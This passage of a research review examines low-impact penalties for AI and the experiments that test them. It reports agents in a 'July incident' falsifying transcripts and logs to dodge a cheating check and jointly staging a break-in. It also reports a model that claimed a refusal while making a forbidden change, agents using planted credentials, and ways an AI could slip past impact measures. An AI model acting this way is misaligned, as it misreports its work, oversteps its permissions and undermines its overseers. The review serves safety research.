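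The agents in the July incident worked hard to corrupt a measure. They believed that the scorer would read the transcripts of their work and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. METR found falsified passages, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, took part in the investigation. His summary of the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that agents changed some of the activity logs they could reach, although the investigators did not see them alter the authoritative copy. The agents had inferred the scorer's check from a published paper about the test, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer never ran it.

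This shows that designers can't assume an AI will leave alone the records they use to judge it. It doesn't show that an AI would rewrite its own beliefs, which is much harder than falsifying a transcript.

A corrupted model would eventually make bad predictions. If the AI keeps forecasting a stable price for steel and the price keeps rising, its model contains either an error or a deliberate distortion. Designers can check for corruption earlier by keeping a copy of the original forecasting model and scoring the same plans with both versions. If the current model gives a plan an R of 0.01 and the copy gives it 0.5, the way the model scores plans has changed.

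The best protection is probably to have a separate forecaster calculate R on machines the AI can't reach. But a forecaster that stays fixed while the AI learns will gradually become less informed than the AI. The AI could then carry out plans whose effects only it can predict, without tampering with the forecaster. If the designers update the forecaster with what the AI has learned, they give the AI a way to influence it.

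### Effects that arrive too late

Each variable is measured at a particular date, so the set can miss harm that comes after the last date. Suppose the last date is fifty years away, and an AI designs a cheap concrete for dams that starts to crumble after sixty years. The dams hold for the whole measured period, and the forecasts for power, water and population stay close to the baseline. R is low even if the AI can predict exactly when the dams will fail.

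Naiff and Goel describe the same difficulty for an AI that compares its plan with doing nothing from now on. Someone has to choose the period over which the AI compares them. If the AI chooses its whole plan for that period at once, it can reverse some effects before the period ends and let others happen afterwards.

They don't think all such reversals are bad. A robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. Long delays are more dangerous, because people may have built their lives around a change by the time the AI undoes it. If an AI diverts a river and puts it back thirty years later, the variables return to their baseline values, but anyone who has settled on the dry bed loses their home.

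The variables can also miss harm that happens between measurement dates. An AI that shuts down a country's ports for a week may leave annual GDP almost unchanged if firms catch up over the rest of the year. Weekly shipping figures would reveal the shutdown. Armstrong's rule of penalizing the largest deviation at any moment would cover both the shutdown and the diverted river if the set had variables for those moments.

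Designers could extend the list much further into the future. A reader of the 2012 post objected that the world in 100 million years will look very different just because people used the AI, so the largest deviation over all time would be enormous whatever the AI did. The reader suggested giving later deviations exponentially less weight. But the AI could then work out how long to delay a harm so that it barely counts. If the weight falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every ten years, a disaster a century from now counts for only 1/22,000 of what it would count today.

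Even without a discount, distant harm tends to score less, because forecasts get vaguer. Suppose a plan would lower a country's GDP by $50 billion. If the AI can forecast next year's GDP with a typical error of $10 billion, and the errors follow a bell curve, the total variation distance between the two forecasts is about 0.99. If the loss comes in fifty years, when the typical error is $250 billion, the distance is only about 0.08. (All these figures are invented.)

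Reviewers can look for delayed harm by scoring the same plan with sets of variables that end after 5, 50 and 500 years. If R jumps when they move the last date, the plan has effects that a shorter set would miss. Where forecasts are too vague for this, it is best to track the present conditions that the later harm depends on. The dams fail in sixty years because of what builders pour today, so a variable for the composition of concrete would change at once. So would variables for the land that the AI's allies buy or the software that they install. Delay is therefore partly a problem of missing variables, although designers would have to think of concrete before they could include it.

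### Several AIs with small impacts

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. Suppose each AI can use up 1% of the water left in an aquifer before its penalty becomes too high. The second AI's baseline is a world in which the first has already taken its share, so it can take another 1% of what remains. After a hundred AIs have each stayed within this limit, only about 37% of the water is left.

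AIs that could replace each other cause a different problem, which Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing. Two AIs have the same task and divide the work, but if either fails to act, the other does all of it. Each reasons that the world would turn out almost the same if it did nothing, so both measure almost no impact, even if they carry out the task disastrously.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce, so that each measures its impact as if the others were off. This works for the backup, but it fails when a harmful plan needs both AIs.

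| | Both on | Only B on | Only A on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either AI can do the harm alone | Harm | Harm | Harm | No harm |
| The harm needs both AIs | Harm | No harm | No harm | No harm |

If A assumes that B is on, it compares "both on" with "only B on" and finds no difference when either AI can do the harm alone, so the plan goes undetected. If A assumes that B is off, it compares "only A on" with "both off" and finds no difference when the harm needs both AIs. Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use the second case in their asteroid example, where each AI treats its own coordinate for the laser as harmless. Two AIs could each supply half of something dangerous in the same way.

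Only a comparison of "both on" with "both off" detects the harm in both rows. To make it, the designers would have a single random event decide whether the whole group of AIs starts. In the July incident, the agents together reached goals that METR thinks they could not have reached alone. But because about 700 took part, the attack would probably have gone ahead without any particular one of them. A penalty that compared the world with and without a single agent would therefore have been close to zero for nearly all of them. If one signal had started the entire test, the penalty would have compared the world with the break-in to the world without it.

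This is practical for agents that one company launches together, but much harder for AIs that belong to different companies and start at different times. Nobody controls a common switch, and a world without any of them might differ so much from the actual one that even harmless work would seem to have a large impact. Reviewers can at least recalculate R with one AI switched off, then all its copies, then every AI working on related tasks. A sharp rise in R shows a joint effect that the individual scores didn't reflect.

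Building a helper is a less effective way around this measure. Some rival penalties measure the AI's own abilities instead of the state of the world. Attainable utility preservation, for instance, penalizes an AI for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. Naiff and Goel explain that an AI can get around a limit on gaining abilities by creating a more powerful helper, as long as it doesn't control the helper once the helper starts to act. The AI's own abilities stay the same while the helper does what the AI wants. Persuading a person to do the work can have the same effect.

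An action changes the coarse variables by the same amount whether the AI or a helper takes it. If a helper buys up the world's steel, the price rises just as it would if the AI had bought it. Naiff and Goel add that power still lets an AI do more within the constraint, though they think power weakens this penalty less than it weakens penalties on losing the ability to reach particular states of the world.

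The baseline must also exclude the helper. Arbital describes an AI that builds a backup during one task and treats it as part of the background in the next. This can happen if the baseline is reset for each task, but not with Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in which the AI was never turned on and so never built the backup. However, according to Arbital, counting impact across tasks creates other bad incentives. The AI might influence its programmers to give it less impactful tasks, or set up a weather-control system early on so that its later actions disturb the weather less.

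### Which failures a longer list would cure

| Failure | What more variables would do | What they would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Harm outside the set | Cure it, if they measure the right kind of thing | Kinds of harm nobody has thought of |
| Harm too small for the bins | Cure it, if they are fine enough | Telling the harm apart from the AI's normal operation |
| Holding variables by force | Help while the AI is still gaining control | An AI already in control |
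| False readings | Help, if the instruments are independent | An AI that controls all of the instruments |
| A corrupted world model | Nothing | The whole problem |
| Delay | Help, if they track early preparations or later dates | Vague long-range forecasts |
| Several AIs | Almost nothing | The choice of which AIs to switch off in the baseline |

The corrupted model and the wrong baseline affect every variable. If the AI's model no longer connects its actions to the world, both forecasts will agree for every variable, however many are tracked. If the baseline already contains a backup AI that would do the same damage, no variable will differ from its baseline value. In the model of escape, q is zero for such plans, so adding variables never reduces how many escape.

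Designers should therefore decide who calculates the forecasts and which AIs are switched off in the baseline before they spend years collecting variables. Adding variables helps most against harm that the current set doesn't track. Given the July incident, the first additions should probably be records of who controls which computers.

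## What tests in simulated worlds and software have shown

No one appears to have tested Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, in the real world or in a small model of it. A proper test would need a large set of coarse variables, forecasts of each variable with the AI on and with it off, and an AI capable enough to look for gaps in the set. The closest experiments have only some of these. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers trained small agents to do tasks in grid worlds under various impact penalties. More recently, researchers have given language-model agents ordinary office work and checked what the agents changed in the software. These worlds are small enough to record almost completely, so the experiments can show what goes wrong even when hardly any variable is missing.

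### A grid world that can run twice

*SafeLife 1.0*, by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is either alive or dead. A dead square comes to life when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living square survives only if it has two or three living neighbours. Removing one living square can therefore make a whole pattern collapse.

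An agent moves around the grid and adds or removes life. It earns points for filling blue squares or for clearing away red patterns. Disturbing the green patterns nearby doesn't affect its score, but they are fragile, and an agent that takes the shortest route to its goal often destroys them. Wainwright and Eckersley wanted to know whether an agent could learn to leave them alone without anyone telling it to.

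Their side-effect score compares two versions of the same board. One contains the agent, and the other runs for the same number of steps without it. Both then continue for another thousand steps, and the scorer calculates the fraction of those steps for which each square was green. A test board has 26 × 26 squares, so each version yields 676 fractions. The score is the earth-mover distance between the two sets, which is the least work needed to turn one set into the other if each fraction were a heap of soil. Moving a permanently green square one place adds about 0.20 to the score, moving it five places adds about 0.76, and destroying it adds 1.

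Because the scorer averages before it subtracts, unpredictable changes have little effect on the score. Some boards contain spawners, which keep creating yellow life at random. On these boards, two runs without any agent still differ by about 10% of the average number of random squares. Four times as many samples would halve the difference. Lindner and colleagues later proposed a similar comparison as a penalty, but SafeLife uses it only to score agents that have finished training, because it requires a second run of the world without the agent. A simulator can provide that run, but an AI acting in the real world would have to rely on its forecasts.

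During training, Wainwright and Eckersley used a much simpler penalty. The agent lost a fixed amount for every square that differed from the start of the level, rather than from a world without the agent. Squares that held the agent or its goals were exempt. They kept the penalty value-neutral because the agent was supposed to avoid side effects without knowing which ones the test would measure, and they considered it cheating to penalize damage to green squares in particular.

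The table shows some of the results. Damage is a fraction of the most that was possible on each board.

| Task | Penalty weight | Share of task done | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add life, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | none present |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | none present |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | none present |
| Remove life, no spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | none present |
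| | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | none present |
| | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | none present |
| Remove life, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On boards without spawners, a penalty weight of 2 reduced the damage to green patterns by about 63% in both tasks, but the agents also did 30% to 44% less of their work.

Spawners made the penalty harmful. Damage to yellow patterns was 0.09 without the penalty, about what chance alone produces, and 0.91 with a penalty weight of 0.5. Every new yellow square counted as a departure from the starting state, so the agent destroyed yellow patterns to bring the board closer to that state. It also stayed on the level for an average of 988 steps, close to the limit of 1,000, while an agent without the penalty finished in 131. The penalty did little to protect the green patterns.

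This is a small version of Yudkowsky's objection that a penalized AI would forcibly keep the world from changing. The fault was in the baseline. Without the agent, the yellow patterns would have kept growing, so a penalty that used that outcome as its baseline would have counted destroying them as a large impact. A longer list of variables would not have helped, because the penalty already covered the yellow squares. The agent was a small neural network with four layers, but its limited ability does not explain the behavior, since a more capable agent with the same objective would probably have destroyed the patterns faster.

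The agent lost reward when a square departed from its starting state and regained the same amount if it restored the square. Without discounting, these losses and gains cancel over a whole run, and the total penalty is the penalty weight times the number of squares that differ at the end. An agent could then destroy a pattern and rebuild it with no net penalty. In practice these agents had a reason not to, because they valued reward at each step 3% less than at the one before, so reward regained a hundred steps later was worth only about 5% of the reward originally lost. Under Armstrong's rule of penalizing the largest deviation at any moment, rebuilding the pattern would not have cancelled any of the penalty.

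The world without the agent can be a bad baseline too. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) tests several penalties in small grid worlds, one of which has a vase on a conveyor belt. Taking the vase off the belt makes the world differ from how it would have been without the agent. Penalties that counted changes in both directions gave the agent a reason to undo this useful work by putting the vase back. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline has the same weakness, which Arbital's cancer example illustrates.

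In the vase world, the incentive disappeared when the penalty compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, which is called a stepwise baseline. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that this baseline can be dangerous. If an AI is driving a car, doing nothing means letting go of the wheel, and that may seem to be the least disruptive choice.

### Tracking abilities instead of facts

Attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in an agent's abilities, also uses a stepwise baseline. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested it in SafeLife. The designers give the agent one or more auxiliary rewards, which are scores for goals unrelated to its task. The agent never has to pursue these goals. It only estimates how well it could do if it tried, and loses points when an action changes the estimate. With the notation adapted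 to match the rest of the subject, its reward for taking action a in state s is

r(s, a) − (μ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here r is the reward for the task, n is the number of auxiliary rewards, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the agent's estimate of how much of auxiliary reward i it could collect if it first took action a. A robot that smashes a machine becomes less able to achieve many goals, so it gets a penalty. If it walks across the factory floor, it can walk back, so the penalty is small.

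Turner and colleagues created the auxiliary reward without reference to green patterns. They let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to estimate how much of this reward it could obtain, and then 3.9 million learning its task under the penalty.

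On a board with spawners, the resulting agent caused 39% as much damage as an unpenalized agent and earned 111% as much reward. On three kinds of board without spawners, it caused about 28%, 63% and 75% as much damage as the unpenalized agent.

Turner and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty close to Wainwright and Eckersley's, based on the distance between the current board and the starting one. On boards with spawners, these agents wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. Without spawners, they avoided side effects well. In two of the three tasks, they did less damage than the agents with attainable utility preservation, though they earned less reward.

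Those two results are the best experimental evidence that broad coverage can protect things nobody has named, but they come from unusually favourable conditions. When nothing on the board changes by itself, the board would stay in its starting state without the agent, so the agent causes every change. The board also has no butterfly effects that could hide deliberate damage among accidental changes. Finally, the penalty covered every square, including the green ones on which the test depended.

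Even on these boards, distance from the starting state was a crude measure. Turner and colleagues note that it treats moving a box the same as wedging it irreversibly into a corner. Attainable utility preservation distinguishes the two because the agent can undo only the first.

### How many auxiliary rewards helped

Turner and colleagues compared agents with one, two, four and eight auxiliary rewards on a SafeLife board without spawners. One reward worked well, and more than two worked poorly. This surprised them because adding auxiliary rewards in Turner's earlier toy environments had reduced side effects without hurting task performance, and one of those environments had needed about five. SafeLife has billions of possible states, while the toy environments had dozens, so one might have expected it to need more.

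Turner and colleagues attribute this to strong correlations among the agent's abilities. Destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve, so almost any one goal can reveal the loss. In the model of escape, such a goal would be a variable with a high q. A single variable that exposes half of all harmful plans is as effective as 693 independent variables that each expose one in a thousand. If they are right, designers could gain more by finding a few variables with a high q than by collecting millions of weak ones.

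However, the comparison is weak evidence against larger sets. According to the paper, the compressed view of the board remained a single number as the number of auxiliary rewards increased, so the extra rewards would have been copies or multiples of the first. If so, the poor results with four and eight rewards came from something other than wider coverage, perhaps the difficulty of training several estimates. An experiment with independent variables might turn out differently.

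The formula would also make a larger set less sensitive to any single loss, because it averages the changes. If an action destroys one of eight abilities and leaves the others intact, the penalty is an eighth of what it would be if that ability were the only one in the set. A penalty based on the largest change does not have this problem.

The penalty weight was again hard to set. Turner and colleagues raised it gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn its task before the penalty became strong. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. Starting low reverses Armstrong and Levinstein's procedure, and is safe only because damage in a simulator has no real consequences.

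### Software that records every change

Researchers who study language-model agents have mostly worked with databases, where software can compare every record before and after a task. AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld's 101 tables contain 370,000 rows representing about 100 people. The World Development Indicators could provide roughly that many values in a year. For each of 750 tasks, AppWorld checks the final state of the database against several handwritten conditions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) calls AppWorld the closest earlier benchmark to its own because both check for unexpected modifications.

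In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) apply the idea more strictly. They built working copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file-storage service Box and the project-management service Linear. Their software saves every table before and after a task and lists every record the agent added, deleted or modified. Each task has a list of expected changes, and the agent fails if it makes any other change, even if it did everything it was asked to do.

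The only exceptions are fields that Pysklo and colleagues set the software to ignore, such as the time of a record's last update. These fields change no matter what the agent does, just like an AI's own electricity consumption.

In one task, the agent must find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled one and tag the other. The task's list of allowed changes therefore has to include one deletion and one new tag. If the agent instead deletes the correctly filed copy and tags the misfiled one, the database still loses one file and gains one tag, so a penalty that only counted changed records would be the same for the mistake and the correct result. Tracking every record shows exactly what changed, but judging which deletion was right requires the list for this task.

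Nine language models scored between 38.0 and 88.1 out of 100 when they had no documentation for the services. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, passed 76% of the 224 tasks, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, passed 29%. These results don't measure how often the agents caused side effects, because an agent could also fail by leaving its work unfinished.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* separates the two kinds of failure. It tests eleven language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a set of permitted changes, apart from a few that are mere bookkeeping. Anything else the agent successfully changes counts as collateral damage:

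collateral damage = changes made − (changes permitted by the task + bookkeeping)

The models made changes outside the permitted set in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. They did so in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal, so measuring success alone would have missed those changes. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though both achieved the goal in 86% to 91% of runs. All eleven models date from early 2026 or before, so current models may have different rates.

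Agents did worst on ambiguous requests. In one task, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but Alice has sent two messages with the same subject. No changes are permitted, because the agent should first ask which message the user means. Agents made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs on such tasks, compared with a collateral-damage rate of 8.4% on the others. Forwarding either message would look ordinary in a record of the mailbox, and it counts as a violation only because the request was ambiguous.

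People did not always agree about what the agents were allowed to do. Three annotators who had not worked on the paper reviewed a sample of changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 of them and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but the others remained in dispute. Even with a complete record of the agents' changes, the amount of measured damage depends heavily on which changes count. The overall rate was 15.2%, but it would be 7.6% if only changes visible to outsiders counted.

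### When the same change can be harmless or harmful

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gives language-model agents tasks in simulated customer-service and IT departments. After every run, the test software copies the whole database and compares the copy with the starting state, ignoring columns that change on their own. Separate rules for each task then determine which differences count as damage and how serious they are.

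One task forbids the agent to make a technical change until an advisory board approves it. The agent can alter the same column in the same way before or after approval, but it does harm only if it acts before. A penalty on the size of the change could not distinguish the two cases. Resetting the column would not undo the harm, because the approval would still be missing. Designers could add the approval as another variable, but they would need to know the rule that connects it to the column.

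Agents also behaved differently from one run to the next. On the approval task, Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 12 of 16. Khurdi found no task in the main test set on which a model caused damage every time. At a damage rate of 5 in 32, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Someone testing an impact penalty would also need to repeat each test many times.

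Comparing the databases showed that one family of models made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused to. A person or another AI that read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. This supports one part of the coarse-variable proposal, measuring effects on the world instead of trusting the agent's reports, as long as the agent cannot falsify the measurements.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, show how much a result can depend on which data count as protected. They gave small language models hazardous tasks in nine kinds of database and counted the runs that permanently destroyed protected rows. In 215 of the 392 runs with such losses, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. One task had told it to remove everything except five named tables, which did not include the backup. The agent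 followed the instruction but destroyed something its owner would probably have wanted. The loss rate for the MySQL database is 15% if lost backups count and 7% if only original rows do.

Kaya and colleagues also tried to measure how often agents attempted to cause damage. Their measure missed some updates in databases that do not use ordinary tables and counted many changes the agents had been asked to make. At first, attempted damage seemed to vary 4.1 times as much between databases as between models. When they included most of the missed updates, the ratio fell to between 2.5 and 2.9. So a list of tracked variables can have gaps even in software, where designers can in principle record everything.

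### What a record of changes cannot show

A before-and-after comparison records only changes, so it misses an agent that only reads data. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's login details in one of the tables, and agents found and used them in 24 of 4,032 runs. Reading the details would not have changed any rows. Such a comparison could also miss much of the known harm in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

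A copy of a service can also omit some effects of an agent's actions. Pysklo and colleagues reproduced the responses that an agent would get from Slack or Google Calendar, but not internal effects such as notifications and analytics. Creating an event in the real calendar might send emails to dozens of people, but only the event would appear in the copy. The comparison therefore covers every change in the copy but could miss real-world effects like these.

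Pysklo and colleagues measured side effects but did not penalize the agents for them during training. Their agents made mistakes by misreading requests or doing more than the user wanted, and had no reason to search the list of variables for gaps. A low-impact agent would have a reason, because it is penalized for changing the listed variables. These tests can therefore show which accidents a list would catch, but not how well it would work against an AI that was trying to get around it.

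*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a penalty on language-model agents, but for only one kind of harm. The agents can grant each other favours that sometimes damage the work of an absent team. When the researchers penalized such damage, the share of risky favours that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. More than half of the original harm rate remained, even though the researchers had specified the exact harm they wanted to prevent.

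The table compares what the main experiments tracked with what they missed.

| Test | What it tracked | How many quantities | Who chose them | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeLife 1.0*, final score | How often each square was green | 676 on each test board | Wainwright and Eckersley | Damage to other colours, unless scored separately |
| *SafeLife 1.0*, training penalty | Squares that differed from the start | Nearly every square | Wainwright and Eckersley, who included all but the agent and its goals | The difference between natural growth and the agent's effects |
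| Turner and colleagues | The agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | A neural network trained on random exploration | 28% to 75% of the damage that an unpenalized agent did |
| AppWorld | The databases of nine simulated apps | 370,000 rows | Its designers, with hand-written checks for each task | Effects outside the nine apps |
| Pysklo and colleagues | Every record in copies of four services | All records, except ignored fields | Language models and human reviewers, who set the permitted changes | Reading, notifications and other effects outside the copies |
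| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Every change to emails, calendars and tickets | All successful changes | Its authors, with a permitted set for each task | Reading, and how serious each violation was |
| Khurdi | The full contents of a business database | All rows, except columns that vary by themselves | Khurdi, with damage rules for 20 tasks | Missing approvals, unless a task's rules covered them |
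| Kaya and colleagues | Permanent loss of protected rows, and attempted damage | Protected rows in nine kinds of database | The three authors | Some attempted updates |
| *The Helpful Agent Problem* | Harm to an absent team | 1 | Its authors | Any other kind of harm |

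## Whether broad coverage can replace knowing what people value

Most of the software tests worked only because someone had decided which changes each task permitted. The coarse-variable proposal is meant to make such decisions unnecessary. If the variables cover enough of the world, an AI that keeps them all close to the baseline should also leave alone whatever people care about, even if its designers never specify what that is.

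### Why impact might be easier to define than value

Naiff and Goel doubt that a useful impact measure can avoid human values entirely. But they give several reasons why learning what counts as a large impact should be easier than learning everything people value, and those reasons are also the best case for relying on broad coverage.

Harm usually disturbs many other things, so a variable can be useful even if nobody cares about it. Naiff and Goel give the example of the moon. People may not value the moon for itself, but its disappearance would have so many knock-on effects that it clearly counts as a high impact. They require that whenever such a proxy changes significantly, something people care about changes too, which prevents false alarms. For safety, at least one proxy must also change whenever something people care about changes. The moon doesn't meet this second condition, since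 an AI could kill everyone on Earth without moving it. A long list of variables is supposed to include some other proxy for every harm, but nobody has measured how likely those variables are to reveal a given harm.

An impact measure can also contain more errors without causing harm than a learned measure of human welfare can. If designers accept only plans with an impact below some limit ε, the measure has to be accurate mainly for plans below ε. If it scores a famine at 50 and a war at 80 when the famine has the larger impact, the AI still avoids both, as long as both scores are above ε. An AI that maximizes a learned measure of human welfare has no such margin, because it pursues whichever outcome scores highest, even if that score is a mistake. Naiff and Goel add that designers can deliberately err towards caution, since overestimating an impact only makes the AI less useful.

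If no variable on the list responds to some harm, the measure underestimates that harm. The harm scores close to zero, so the plan's total falls below the threshold ε, where accuracy matters. Scaling up the scores as a precaution doesn't help, because doubling a score near zero leaves it near zero.

People probably also agree more about which changes are big than about which are good. Naiff and Goel write that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful, but not that it was desirable. Where people disagree about a plan's impact, designers could have the AI use the highest estimate.

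Invasions are easy cases, but the annotators in *Task Success Is Not Enough* could not settle every dispute about ordinary changes to emails and calendars. Using the highest estimate also gives every person a veto. If each person would object to one harmless plan in a thousand, independently of the others, a panel of 5,000 people would block 99.3% of harmless plans.

### Deciding what counts as large

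An AI that tracks many variables still has to compare a change in one with a change in another. Armstrong argued in 2021 that this comparison depends on human values, which define what counts as a "large" or "dangerous" impact. In Armstrong's example, an AI slightly unbalances the Earth, which eventually makes the planets' orbits deviate. Measured by the mass displaced, these deviations outweigh the death of every human, so the AI might even kill everyone to balance out its effect on the orbits.

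A measure of impact based on mass would be lopsided. The Earth has roughly 15 trillion times the mass of all living people, so if impact is mass times distance, moving the Earth one metre counts as much as moving everyone alive 15 trillion metres, about three times the distance from the Sun to Neptune.

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty doesn't use mass and ignores effects the AI can't predict, but in the example the AI can estimate the deviations. A penalty based on the largest change in any variable would give every plan nearly the maximum score, because every plan shifts the orbits, and killing everyone would add almost nothing. If the designers added up the changes instead, the deaths would count, but the weight of each kind of change would depend on how many variables tracked it. A list with a thousand orbital positions and one population figure would give the orbits a thousand times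 as much weight as the population. The designers could sensibly leave out orbits in the distant future, but they would do so because people care more about other things.

Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, agreed with Armstrong that "large" and "dangerous" depend on human values, but thought this a very weak conclusion, because any superintelligent AI will contain some information about human values. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a great deal of it, and Shah thought its makers would have had to try very hard to keep it out. He rejected the stronger claim that designers must build in all of human values. He wanted the AI to behave like a well-motivated human assistant, who needs to know something about an employer's values but doesn't need to settle exotic philosophical cases.

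Shah applied this to an AI whose actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, when both would take the world into uncharted territory. A good assistant would describe the two possibilities, give true and useful information about their consequences, and ask which one the person wants. If the AI could predict that the answer would depend on the order of its questions, it should ask how the person would like to be asked. If that didn't settle it, the AI could choose at random or take some average.

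But an AI can know things that its objective never uses. An AI with a penalty on mass times distance might know that people care more about their lives than about the orbits and still act on the penalty. The designers would have to connect the penalty to that knowledge, and any errors in it would carry over to the penalty. Alexander Turner, the lead author of the SafeLife experiments with attainable utility preservation, once gave this as a reason to keep values out of impact measures, in a list of criteria he no longer endorses. People want an impact measure as a safeguard in case an AI learns the wrong values, so it shouldn't depend on the AI learning values correctly.

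### Effects that people want

Designers who want a cancer cure need to permit its intended effects without permitting everything else that follows from it. In Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky argues that separating the two depends on what people value. People noticing that they are healthy would be a consequence of the cure, and so would the cure replicating and consuming the biosphere. The difference is that people would be happy only with the first. If the designers have to teach the AI this difference, they lose the simplicity that made "low impact" seem easier to define than "low badness".

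Yudkowsky considers making the distinction without relying on values, by permitting whatever follows from most ways of doing the task. Nearly every way of painting cars pink leads people to notice that their cars are pink, but few ways involve paint that keeps replicating. The rule gives the wrong answer for shutting down a nuclear power plant if nine out of ten ways of doing so release a little radioactivity. It would permit a small release as a typical consequence, although people would want the AI to err on the side of releasing none. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a better rule exists.

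A similar difficulty arises when the AI's task is one step in a larger plan to prevent a catastrophe. Preventing it would count as an enormous impact, so the AI might carry out its step in whichever way was least likely to work.

This objection matters more for some tasks than for others. The owners of a paperclip factory want a thousand clips and hardly any other effects, so the designers need to permit almost no side effects. For a cancer cure, a short list of approved effects might be enough. The designers would then have to make a few value judgements for each task, which is much less work than describing everything people value.

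### Changes in what people can do

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner argues that designers should start by asking why people think something is a big deal, rather than how different two states of the world are. He answers that it changes how well people can get what they want. He also spent three minutes listing counterexamples to the rival idea that impact is a change in the identities of objects, including losing your keys, failing a critical test, losing much of your memory, and taking a pill that makes you think murder is acceptable. Each matters a great deal to the person but leaves nearly every object in the world as it was.

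A commenter on Turner's post adds the example of a large pile of money. If the money is fifty steps away, its owner cares little whether it is in front of them or behind. If it is on the moon, the owner cannot reach it, so moving it to Alpha Centauri, about 100 million times farther away, changes nothing for them.

Turner accepts that something physical must change for an event to feel impactful. A complete enough list of variables might therefore register every impact, but the size of the change could still be a poor guide to how much it matters. Coarse variables partly avoid this problem because many, such as prices and employment, reflect what people can get. But they describe whole populations, so a disaster for one family would barely change them.

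Turner's account has its own problems as the basis for a penalty. One commenter pointed out that the AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to calculate how its actions affect what people can get. Without that understanding, it would either do nothing or make many mistakes. A second commenter thought that small errors about people's goals would do less damage in a penalty than in the AI's main objective, so designers would not have to solve value learning completely.

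Participants also noticed that such a penalty could reward deception. If the AI has to preserve people's own estimates of how well they can do, it has a reason to distract a driver who is about to realize that he is heading for a cliff, because the realization would lower his estimate. Turner agreed that the formulas were not good enough to use as an explicit objective. He presents the theory as an explanation of why people find things impactful. Attainable utility preservation, the penalty he developed, measures the AI's own abilities, so it doesn't need to model people's goals.

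Turner has also warned against concluding too quickly that a problem requires information about values. He thinks designers should be able to build an AI that does only small things without fully specifying values, even though the task may seem to require a list of everything people dislike. As a check, he suggests asking whether the same reasoning would make wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal, look like a problem about values. An AI that judges every plan by its present goal has no reason to seize the signal, whatever the goal is, so designers do not need human values to prevent this, even though they might think they need them to distinguish earned rewards from stolen ones.

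In the same discussion, Turner conjectured, with low confidence, that an impact measure can have only two of three properties: it allows large useful effects, it doesn't need a ready-made description of the world, and it assumes very little about human values. A measure that tracks coarse variables needs such a description, so it lacks the second property. If Turner is right, an AI using this measure might be able to do a lot of good and avoid catastrophe without knowing much about what people want. He gave no argument for the conjecture at the time.

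### What an incomplete objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what can happen when an AI's goal includes only some of the things people care about. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so only some combinations are possible, which they write as C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the world and C increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum, b. The AI's goal covers J of the attributes, with J less than L. Its score increases with each of those J attributes, and the AI raises the score as far as it can.

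Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the AI's goal ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its goal. That would raise its score, so the state could not have been final.

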